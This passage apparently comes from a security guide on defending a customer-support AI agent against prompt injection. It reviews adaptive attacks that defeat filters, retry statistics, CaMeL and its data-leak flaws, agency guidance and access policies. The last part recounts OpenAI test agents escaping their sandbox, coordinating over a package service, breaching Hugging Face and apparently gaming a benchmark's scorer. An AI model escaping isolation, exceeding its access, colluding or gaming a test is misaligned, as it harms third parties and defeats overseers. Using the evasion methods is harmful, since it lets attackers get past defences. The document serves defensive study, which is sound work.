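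The software that checks permissions should fill in the authority field, as Goli recommends, and the system that carried out the action should record the result, so that neither depends on the agent's own account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter approach in which every agent or service that passes on a request signs its contribution. The signatures prove where the request came from and that it was authorised, but the method fails if any vendor in the chain does not support it.

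Storage is affordable if the company keeps full prompts only where they matter. At 100,000 actions a day and 2 kilobytes each, the minimum records take up 200 megabytes a day, or 73 gigabytes a year. Adding a 100-kilobyte prompt to every record would bring the yearly total to about 3.7 terabytes, most of it sensitive. *Authorization Architectures* suggests full records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. For this company, high-risk actions would include sending email outside the company, changing customer records and running any command that uses an access key.

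The harmless ticket can test these records too. An analyst who did not set up the test gets only the message number of the resulting email, and the company measures how long the analyst takes to find the ticket.

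## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

The company's harmless ticket shows what its tools record, but it tests only one fixed message. An attacker whose first ticket fails can reword it and send another. Suppose the company buys a filter that scans tickets for hidden instructions, and the filter blocks all 50 attacks in the seller's demonstration. An adaptive attacker may still get past it.

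### Why a filter can pass a test and then fail

A fixed test set contains only attacks that somebody has already written, and the filter's makers may have trained it on very similar ones. The filter can then score well by recognising familiar wording. Real attackers can also retry. Anyone who can open free accounts can send hundreds of tickets, so even a filter that stops 99% of attempts will probably let some through.

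An agent sometimes scores well because of its underlying model rather than its added defence. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, ran a fixed set of attacks against agents with no added defence. The attacks succeeded in 0.3% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5, but in 43% to 88% of cases on GPT-4o-mini, depending on the kind of task. Almost any filter would appear effective if tested with the Claude agent. If the vendor of the support agent later switched to a weaker model, the company would see how much protection the filter itself provided.

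An attack can also arrive by a route that the filter doesn't inspect. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find injections. The attacker can produce images as well as text, and one of its attacks was a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a hostile web address on it. A filter that checks only the text of a ticket would let the receipt through. An update to the agent framework can open such a route by accident, for example if the new version starts passing attachments straight to the model.

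### Twelve defences, tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded. Such evaluations typically used a list of known attacks, or ran general-purpose attack software on a small budget without adapting it to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues adjusted their attacks to each defence and did not limit computing power. Their software repeatedly proposes an attack, tries it, scores the result and uses the score to propose a better one. In one version, a language model rewrites the most successful attempts so far. In another, the researchers train a model by rewarding it for attacks that work. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

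| Type of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and up to 98% for RPO |
| Training the model on known attacks | 100% for StruQ and Circuit Breakers, 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| Separate filters | Above 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

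Some defences let through far more attacks when attackers adapted. On a fixed benchmark, as few as 1% of attacks got past Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of it, or Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request and compares the tool calls. It failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it, so keeping its design secret would not have been enough to protect the agent.

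The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested each defence on its own benchmark. RPO and Circuit Breakers also address a different problem, jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its rules. The conditions favoured the attackers too, since when the researchers attacked the filters, their software had access to each filter's confidence score, which a stranger submitting tickets would not have. The study is strong evidence that a determined attacker can break these defences, but it doesn't show that nine out of ten hostile tickets would succeed.

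### What broke and what held in 2026

Ma and colleagues objected that the earlier attacks often needed human help, which makes them hard to reproduce. They deliberately limited their own attacker, AutoDojo. It gets six rounds to improve each attack, with no information about which defence it faces and no feedback except whether the injection worked. Even so, on GPT-4o-mini it raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose from 0% to only 4.6%.

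*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern. On one small model, the best attack's success rate, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the gap is more informative than the rates.

Three of the ten defences in the AutoDojo study largely held up: Progent, CaMeL and ROPE. They restrict what an agent may do, or which data may influence its actions, instead of trying to recognise hostile text. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent, compared with 52.4% with no defence. Some of the AutoDojo researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent test of it would be useful.

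*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports a second test of Progent. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the researchers used one attack template and a small, weak model, and they say the result doesn't settle the question. Nobody in either study attacked Progent with the resources that Nasr and colleagues used, so the evidence that it withstands adaptive attacks is weaker than the evidence that the filters fail.

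A simpler control, ordinary program code that checks each response before the user receives it, also withstood a long test. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from models under nine arrangements of defences. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while the code check leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Looking for a few known secrets is easier than deciding whether an email to a customer is legitimate, so such a check might not protect the support agent as well.

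The most powerful attacker so far, from Google DeepMind, is a group of 16 agents in eight teams that share notes and their best attempts (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attacks in 87% of 100 scenarios when the attackers had 150 attempts per scenario, and in 66% when they had up to 320. With up to 320 attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood the attacks in only 10% of scenarios, and three open-weight models did so in 1% each.

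These figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product, because the researchers turned off the defences that Google places around its Gemini models. The planted instructions also asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a tutoring booking. A model might have refused plainly malicious actions, so the researchers avoided them to test whether it follows planted instructions at all. They also point out that an attacker can sometimes combine harmless steps into a harmful result.

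OpenAI's results look better. In a test based on an earlier public competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red generated. It held back some attacks and whole types of task for testing, but a low success rate for an attacker that helped train the model is weaker evidence of security than a low success rate for an unfamiliar attacker.

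### What 50 failed attacks prove

If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and no attempt affects another, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The seller's demonstration had 50 attempts and no successes. At 95% confidence, the highest success rate compatible with that result is about 5.8%, the value of p for which (1 − p)^50 = 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation, here 6%.

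Even a low attack success rate matters because attackers can retry. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | Failed attacks needed to rule the rate out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |
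| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 5.8% | 45% | 99.7% | 50 |

So after watching 50 attacks fail, the company can't rule out that an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 100 tickets.

Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each failure. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that started each attempt from scratch with one that could see the results of its earlier attempts. For the same number of attempts, the attacker that could see its earlier results succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with more attempts. An attacker can also practise on a simulation, where whoever monitors the real system would not see the failed attempts. OpenAI let GPT-Red try many messages on a simulation of an AI-run vending business in OpenAI's office. The attack that GPT-Red then used on the real system got the agent to cut an item's price to $0.50.

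Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The actual rate probably rose more slowly because some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist almost everything. The company can therefore learn little from an average about its own support agent, which may be one of the easy cases.

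The attempts in a test can also be too similar. If fifty rewordings of one attack all fail for the same reason, they show little more about the defence than one attempt would.

The calculated limit also applies only to the attacker used in the test. In one comparison by Kurakin and colleagues, three older Gemini models each failed to break Gemini 4 Argon in any of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. For a sample of 100, the formula would put the true rate below 3%. When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, it broke 13 scenarios with the same number of attempts, although the defending model had not changed.

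### Why a second filter adds less than expected

Suppose the company buys two filters that each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses were unrelated, only 1% of attacks would get past both. But if both filters look for text that reads like a command, and 8% of attacks are written as ordinary business information, both will miss that 8%. The pair will then miss slightly more than 8% of attacks overall, about eight times what the company expected. An attacker who discovers the gap will use only attacks of this kind, and the filters will stop almost none of them.

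The AutoDojo study found a weakness of this kind. It sorted tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" specifies the whole action, but an agent asked to do everything on an online to-do list has to read the list to find out what to do. On the open-ended tasks, AutoDojo succeeded 46% to 54% of the time against each of PIGuard, DataFilter and ProtectAI. A planted to-do item looks like the data the user asked for, so it doesn't need to look like an instruction to the model. The support agent does similar work, since it reads tickets to find out what customers want done.

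Ma and colleagues tested the filters one at a time, and an attack that beats one might still fail against another. But Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined. Each added filter also blocks some legitimate messages. If three filters each wrongly block 2% of tickets and their mistakes are unrelated, together they wrongly block almost 6%.

Before buying another product, the company can ask for examples of attacks that its current filter misses and the new product catches. A product that works differently, such as one that limits where the agent may send email, is less likely to fail against the same attacks.

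### The case for imperfect filters

Many attackers will copy a known attack, send it to many companies and move on when it fails, rather than run a swarm of agents. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks, so they are a useful but limited part of a defence. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises against relying on detection alone, but notes that classifiers can reduce attackers' success.

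Resistance also increases the number of attempts an attacker needs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, but success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, an attacker would need roughly 200 attempts per success against Claude and 12 against Gemini.

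More attempts give defenders more chances to notice an attack. Suppose each failed ticket has a 2% chance of alerting the company's staff, who then block the attacker. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the attacker succeeds before being caught about 85% of the time. If a filter cuts the chance per attempt to 1%, the 85% figure falls to about 34%. This benefit depends on someone reviewing the tickets that the filter blocks. It mostly disappears if the attacker can buy the same support product and practise on a private copy.

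Practising on a model other than the target is less useful. In the competition, 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen, an open-weight model, failed against every closed model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) also reports that attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5.

A cheap filter in front of the support agent is therefore probably worth having, but the filter's passing a test would not justify giving the agent access to more customer records.

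### A test for the support agent

Many agent security problems have no standard adversarial test, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, so the company has to write its own. If the vendor agrees, the company can run these tests on the test copy of the agent that it set up for the harmless ticket.

The company first defines the harmful outcome, here an email that sends one customer's details to any address not on that customer's record. After each run, a script checks the mail service for such an email. Hofer and colleagues used this kind of check because a model may claim to have taken an action it never took. The company should also count harmless actions that nobody requested, such as adding a particular tag to the ticket. An agent that adds the tag but refuses to leak data is still following planted instructions.

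Next, the company decides what to assume about the attacker. It can reasonably assume that the attacker knows which filter the vendor uses and can read the agent's replies, but can't see inside the model or read other customers' tickets. Keeping the filter secret from the testers would improve the score without stopping a real attacker who finds out which filter it is.

A result should state the attack budget, because someone can later check "no success in 320 attempts per scenario, using this attacking model" but not "resistant to prompt injection". Reporting results at several budgets also shows whether the attack success rate is still rising with more attempts, as it was for Gemini 4 Argon between 150 and 320.

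The team then has to check that its attacker works by running it against a copy of the agent without the filter. In *RAISED* (2026), researchers tried a published attack program on their defence and others, and in most cases it never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. They did not count this as evidence of robustness. An attacking model may also refuse to write attacks because of its safety training, which would give the defence a perfect score.

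Automated testing need not be expensive. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes how ordinary AI coding assistants read the code of three defences and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. But the company should also include people. In a comparison by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers between them succeeded in every case. GPT-Red has since beaten human attackers in different scenarios, although its developers say people may still find kinds of attack that it would miss. A security tester could work with two employees who answer tickets, since they may know which odd requests the agent tends to accept.

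The company also has to measure how much useful work the defence prevents. In the AutoDojo study, PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Suppose the support agent resolves 450 of 500 ordinary tickets without the filter and 400 with it. At ten minutes each, the 50 extra tickets take staff more than eight hours. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) warns that the usual measures of attack success and usefulness can miss some of a defence's drawbacks, so someone should also read a sample of the agent's replies.

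### When to test again

Adam Gavish of Google's security team writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). Testing once a year would miss most of the changes that can make an old result useless.

| Change | What may have gone wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
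| New model or model version | The old model may have stopped attacks that the filter misses | The full adaptive test |
| New version of the framework or protocol | Some text may no longer pass through the filter | A known attack through every channel, then the full test if anything behaves differently |
| New tool or data source | Attackers have a new way in, or a new action to trigger | An adaptive test of the new channel or action |
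| Wider permissions | An attack that used to be harmless may now do damage | The definition of harm, then the full test |
| Update to the filter | It may miss old attacks or block more ordinary tickets | Known attacks and the usefulness test |
| Much stronger attacking model | The previous tester may have been too weak | The full test with the new attacker |

A newer model isn't always more resistant to attack. Against the weakest attacker in the DeepMind study, the share of scenarios withstood rose from 17% with Gemini 3.6 Flash to 79% with version 3.7, then fell slightly to 76% with version 3.8.

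The release of a stronger attacking model is the easiest trigger to miss because nothing inside the company changes, so someone has to be responsible for watching for it. The contract should also require the vendor to give notice before replacing the model behind the support agent, and to keep the test copy on the same version as the live one.

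## Choosing controls that survive a change of model or framework

Filters need retesting after every change of model or framework. The rule that the support agent may email only the address on a customer's record needs far less attention, because it works the same way whichever model wrote the email. The Frontier Model Forum calls filters and other classifiers probabilistic controls, because they are sometimes wrong, and calls fixed limits on access and actions deterministic controls.

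To survive a change of framework, a limit also has to be outside the agent's own software, because an update can remove a check built into the framework without anyone noticing. For example, if the mail service checks the recipients of the agent's emails, the company can replace the whole agent and keep the rule.

### Six limits and their costs

**Narrow permissions** restrict which data an agent can reach and what it can do. The company could set its customer database to return only the record of the customer who opened the ticket. Then, even if the agent followed the malicious ticket, its first attempt to look up another customer would fail. The company would have to find out what each job needs, and the agent could no longer handle some legitimate requests, such as merging two accounts.

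An agent's tools and permissions matter as much as its access to data. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation* gives the example of an agent that summarises CVs and has a general scripting tool, which it could use to send the CVs anywhere. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on company devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

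Narrow permissions fail when the attacker wants an action that the job requires. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested limits on agents' authority using AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated tasks such as online banking. Of the 18 remaining failures, 14 were attacks that used the same type of action as the real task.

**Short-lived credentials** limit how long a stolen key works. If keys expire after an hour, an attacker who finds a year-old one in a settings file can't use it. The company needs a service to issue the keys, and its agents stop working if that service goes down. The Forum notes that recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day, become less convenient if the agent has to get permission each time. Expiry doesn't help against the malicious ticket, because the agent acts within minutes, while its key is still valid.

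**Isolation** keeps an agent away from other systems. A coding agent in a separate virtual machine can't read keys in the developer's home folder, but the developer has to copy in whatever the agent needs. Isolation fails when someone leaves an opening for convenience or when the isolating software has a flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI's supposedly isolated test agents reached Hugging Face.

**Restricting outbound traffic** limits where data can go. The company can list the addresses that each agent may contact and block the rest. Coding agents read documentation on many sites, so someone has to handle frequent requests to extend the list. Some developers use a looser rule that stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed, because an attacker can make up an address that contains stolen data. Both rules fail when data leaves through an approved service,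 as when postmark-mcp sent its hidden copies by ordinary email.

**Approval for irreversible actions** can stop mistakes as well as attacks. The six agencies say that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Spending 30 seconds checking each of the support agent's 500 daily emails would take someone more than four hours a day. People also start to approve requests without reading them, which the Forum warns can create an "illusion of oversight". In *Bounded Agents*, task completion fell by 8.6 percentage points even with simulated human approval for some of the blocked actions.

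**Rollback** restores an earlier state after something goes wrong. It works for altered customer records, as long as the agent can't alter the backups too, but it can't recall an email that someone has already read. The company has to store old versions, practise restoring them, and redo any legitimate changes that the restoration removes.

### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL combines several of these ideas in the design of the agent itself. It builds on Willison's proposal to use two language models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three main parts:

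- The planner is a language model that sees the user's request but none of the outside content. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
- The quarantined model reads outside content and extracts what the program needs, such as a name or a date. It has no tools.
- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every value with where it came from and who may read it.

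Before each tool call, the interpreter also runs the organisation's policies. Each policy is a small function that checks the tool, the values and their tags, then allows or blocks the call.

In one of their examples, the program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob the text "Meeting at 3pm". An attacker who can post in the channel can't add a step, because the planner wrote the program before any model read the messages. But the attacker could post a false address for Bob, and the quarantined model might return it. The tags show that the address came from a channel where other people can write, so a policy can block the email.

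### CaMeL applied to the support agent

CaMeL assumes that a trusted user makes the request, whereas the support agent's requests come from strangers. The company would therefore have to write the trusted request itself, for example "answer this ticket using the customer's own record". The planner might turn that into five steps:

1. Open the ticket and take the account number from the ticketing system, not from the customer's message.
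2. Have the quarantined model sort the message into delivery, refund, account or other, and pass anything marked "other" to staff.
3. Look up the record for that account number.
4. Have the quarantined model draft a reply from the message and the record.
5. Send the reply to the address on the record.

The hidden instructions reach the quarantined model in steps 2 and 4. They can't cause 40 extra lookups or change the recipient, because neither the number of lookups nor the recipient depends on the message. A policy on the email tool could also check that the recipient is allowed to read every value in the reply, in case a badly written plan includes someone else's data.

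The attacker can still influence the content of the reply. A planted sentence might lead the quarantined model to promise a refund, and the customer could then hold the company to it. The agent would also be less useful. A customer who wants a parcel redirected, an address changed and a relative informed needs steps that the plan doesn't contain. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* surveyed 41 defences and found that most can't support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads.

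The vendor runs the support agent, so only the vendor could rebuild it this way. The company can ask for this design when it renews the contract. Until then, it can put the recipient check in its own mail service.

### Task completion and security

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with two models. They ran each task three times without attacks and also paired each task with nine planted attacks.

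| | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks, both models combined |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 67% with GPT-5.2, 71% with MiMo-v2.5 | 5 of 622 runs |
| CaMeL with policies | 37.5% with either model | 0 of 588 runs |

Planning before reading stopped most of the attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Adding the policies stopped the few attacks that remained, but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. Garby and colleagues cite a separate test in which CaMeL with policies completed 7 of 21 messaging tasks.

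These numbers are rough because the sample is only sixteen tasks and the attack results leave out about 30% of the planned runs, which didn't finish. The researchers also built a rival agent, Randori, which completed 75% of the tasks on GPT-5.2 with its own policies on. Even so, the results suggest a less restrictive way to use CaMeL, with policies only on the tools that can do serious harm. For the support agent, that would be the email tool.

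Randori let through two of 1,296 attacks, both on the same task. The user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Knowing where the instruction came from doesn't help here, because the user asked the agent to follow the file's instructions.

### Later work and criticism

Garby and colleagues also found two ways for secrets to leak past CaMeL's tags. When a program skips a line because of a secret value, such as a bank balance, CaMeL adds no tag to the variable that the line would have changed. That variable can reveal whether the balance is above some threshold, and the program may then send it out as public data. The other leak occurs because CaMeL retries failed plans using code outside the interpreter. Each refusal or success can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, so a 16-digit card number would take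 about 54 attempts. Both leaks are probably harder to exploit than an ordinary injection, because they require a program with a particular structure and an attacker can't write that program directly.

The protection can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent included the summary in its written request to the messaging agent. Although every agent followed CaMeL's rules, the messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider.

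Their remedy sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The gap between the last two figures is tiny, so the demonstration is better evidence for the remedy. The remedy also reduced task completion, though by less with stronger models. If that trend continues, a new model should make this kind of design more useful without weakening its security, whereas a filter may need retraining.

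Agents that work by looking at a screen are a harder case. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare in advance for every likely state of the screen. Plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 in AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still steer the agent between branches of its own plan. For example, most plans include a step that closes cookie notices, so a fake notice inside an advertisement could send the agent to a malicious site.

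CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool call. If isolating a computer from the network needs approval and the plan contains no approval step, the agent may do an hour of analysis before CaMeL refuses the action. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check the whole plan before it starts and ask the planner to repair it if it breaks a policy. Their extension can also enforce rules about what must eventually happen, such as closing every incident ticket, but it blocks some safe plans.

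### The six agencies' guidance

On 1 May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It sorts the risks into five groups:

- Privilege risks come from agents with too much access, or from attackers who steal an agent's identity.
- Design and configuration risks include unvetted components and permission checks that happen only at start-up.
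- Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in harmful ways, with or without an attacker. An agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks arise from connections between agents, where one agent's false output becomes another's input.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent or decision caused a result.

The groups overlap. The malicious support ticket belongs in at least three of them, so they are more useful as a checklist than for classifying incidents.

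The agencies want records of tool use that people can read and a unified log of exchanges between agents. They recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. They admit that complete logs are large, repetitive and hard to search, and they advise storage-efficient methods without saying what to leave out. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that monitoring may include a way to interrupt or halt an agent.

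Until standards mature, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They say organisations should consider whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that limit rules out the support agent, which handles customer records. A company that keeps it anyway could follow the agencies' advice on phased deployment. The agent would first draft replies for staff to send, then later send the simplest kinds itself.

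The guidance contains no test results and little advice on which of its many recommendations to adopt first. Its advice to favor reversibility still suits a fast-changing technology well, because a company can limit and undo damage without predicting which attack will cause it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

The Forum's brief of June 2026 recommends many of the same limits, but gives more weight to their drawbacks. It says deterministic controls alone may not balance security and usefulness, so developers may add classifiers. It advises deployers to weigh restrictions against usability, and suggests that skilled, risk-tolerant users may be able to use agents for sensitive work. The Forum represents companies that sell the models behind agents, so it has an interest in agents being widely used. The agencies have no product to sell, but they also don't bear the losses when restrictions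 keep agents from doing useful work.

The agencies repeatedly recommend human approval, but the Forum acknowledges in its brief that reviewing each output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel. It suggests that people might step in only for consequential or uncertain actions.

The brief's claim that CaMeL "always knows exactly where each piece of data originated" is too strong. CaMeL lost track of data's origin in both the skipped-line leak and the three-agent attack.

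### Rewriting a static policy

Suppose the company's current policy reads:

> Staff may use only Claude Code, Cursor and the approved support agent. All other AI agents are prohibited.

The list is easy to check but goes out of date with every new product. A more durable version describes data, authority and consequences:

An agent that reads text from outside the company may use customer records, source code or access keys only if it is restricted to sending data to destinations approved for its task. Each agent has its own account, only the permissions its task needs, and credentials that expire within a day. A named employee approves any action that moves money, deletes records or cannot be reversed within a day. An agent whose owner cannot show that these limits work may use only public information.

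| New product or feature | Under the old policy | Under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent released next month | Prohibited until someone edits the list | Allowed once its owner shows that the limits work |
| Browser control added to Claude Code | Allowed without review | Allowed only if the limits also cover the browser |
| An agent that a vendor adds to the company's sales software | Prohibited, though nobody may notice it | Limited to public information until it has an owner |
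| A developer's own script that runs a model with tools | Prohibited, even for harmless work | Allowed to use public information straight away |

Parts of the new policy are too vague to enforce. "Text from outside the company" clearly includes a web page, but it is less clear whether it includes a supplier's spreadsheet on a shared drive. The company could define the phrase as anything that a person without a company account wrote or can edit. "Customer records" might or might not include a summary of complaints with the names removed.

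The third rule has a worse problem, because it would require approval for all 500 messages the support agent sends each day, since nobody can reverse an email. The company could exempt emails that go to the address on a customer's record and contain only that customer's data. The mail service can check the address, but checking the contents is harder unless the database has already limited the agent to that customer's record.

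The old list is still useful as an appendix, because a network proxy can block a product by its address but can't detect whether an agent has read outside text, and an employee who wants to install something needs a yes or no. The security team can keep a list of products that have met the four rules and update it in an afternoon without revising the policy.

### Old access problems or new risks?

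Security professionals disagree about how much of this risk is new. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. The six agencies partly agree, since they regard AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and want organisations to secure them within existing frameworks.

By contrast, TechRadar's *Why cybersecurity must evolve for the age of AI agents*, by a cybersecurity executive at Cognizant, argues that traditional controls suit people and applications, and that agents are neither. The Forum likewise describes a new class of challenges. Cosgrove works for the security vendor Mimecast, and Cognizant sells security services, so both have a commercial interest in the answer.

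Opinions on AI security still differ after the July intrusion at Hugging Face. In IT Brew's *How IT pros should think of AI security risk*, Ram Bala, a professor at Santa Clara University, says AI systems need "a very different lens on security". Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute rejects the idea of rogue models and says the responsibility lies with the people who deploy models without adequate controls.

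One way to test the two positions is to ask whether an attack would still work if the agent had only the access its task requires. The malicious support ticket would fail, because answering one customer doesn't require access to 40 other records. The patching agent could not have deleted the firewall logs. Shared keys and forgotten accounts are also familiar problems with known remedies. Cosgrove's position explains these cases well.

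It explains the payment file poorly, because that agent needed to read the file and send money, and the attacker used those same abilities. The same is true of most of the remaining failures in *Bounded Agents*. Ordinary access control can't separate the attack from the task here, because it checks who is acting and what they may do, but not whose text led to the action. Defences such as CaMeL add some of that information. The ideas behind them go back at least to the 1970s, when computer scientists were studying how to track the flow of data through programs, and one of them described the skipped-line leak in 1974.

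A company can start by removing unneeded access, because this also limits the damage from attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It doesn't need to know what share of real incidents belongs to each kind, which a benchmark can't show. For a task like the payment file, the company can have someone check the payee against a record that the file's author can't edit.

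## Responding when an agent acts outside its task

Limits on access won't stop every harmful action, so a company also has to decide in advance how its staff will respond when an agent gets past those limits. The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, because both Hugging Face and OpenAI published detailed timelines. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models with their usual safeguards off. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents got out of their test environment by exploiting flaws in a shared service that supplied software packages.

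*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. They were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

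Many of the agents had tasks that they probably could not complete. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Agents also joined in more often when OpenAI let them work for longer. When a company sorts alerts, it can therefore look more closely at an agent that has been stuck for hours than at one that is making progress.

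### What OpenAI noticed, and when

By mid-May, agents in training were using the package service as a message board to request missing files. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has no evidence that the internet activity in May was part of the later attack. But Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that on 11 June OpenAI began training a highly persistent model that had access to the same service and to messages earlier models had left there.

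On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan for open connections on the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' activity overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. A rebuilt copy was running by 01:16 on 6 July (all times UTC), and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

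The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and stayed active there until 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, an alert about unusual account use led OpenAI's staff to discover a new break-in to the company's own systems. While investigating it, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outsider's account. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials cancelled and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account in its investigation.

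| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First message on the board, 12 May | An OpenAI team notices, about 26 May | About 14 days |
| The team notices | Agents first extract data from Hugging Face, 11 July | About 46 days |
| Alert of 27 June | The same | About 14 days |
| OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | The same | 5 days 9 hours |
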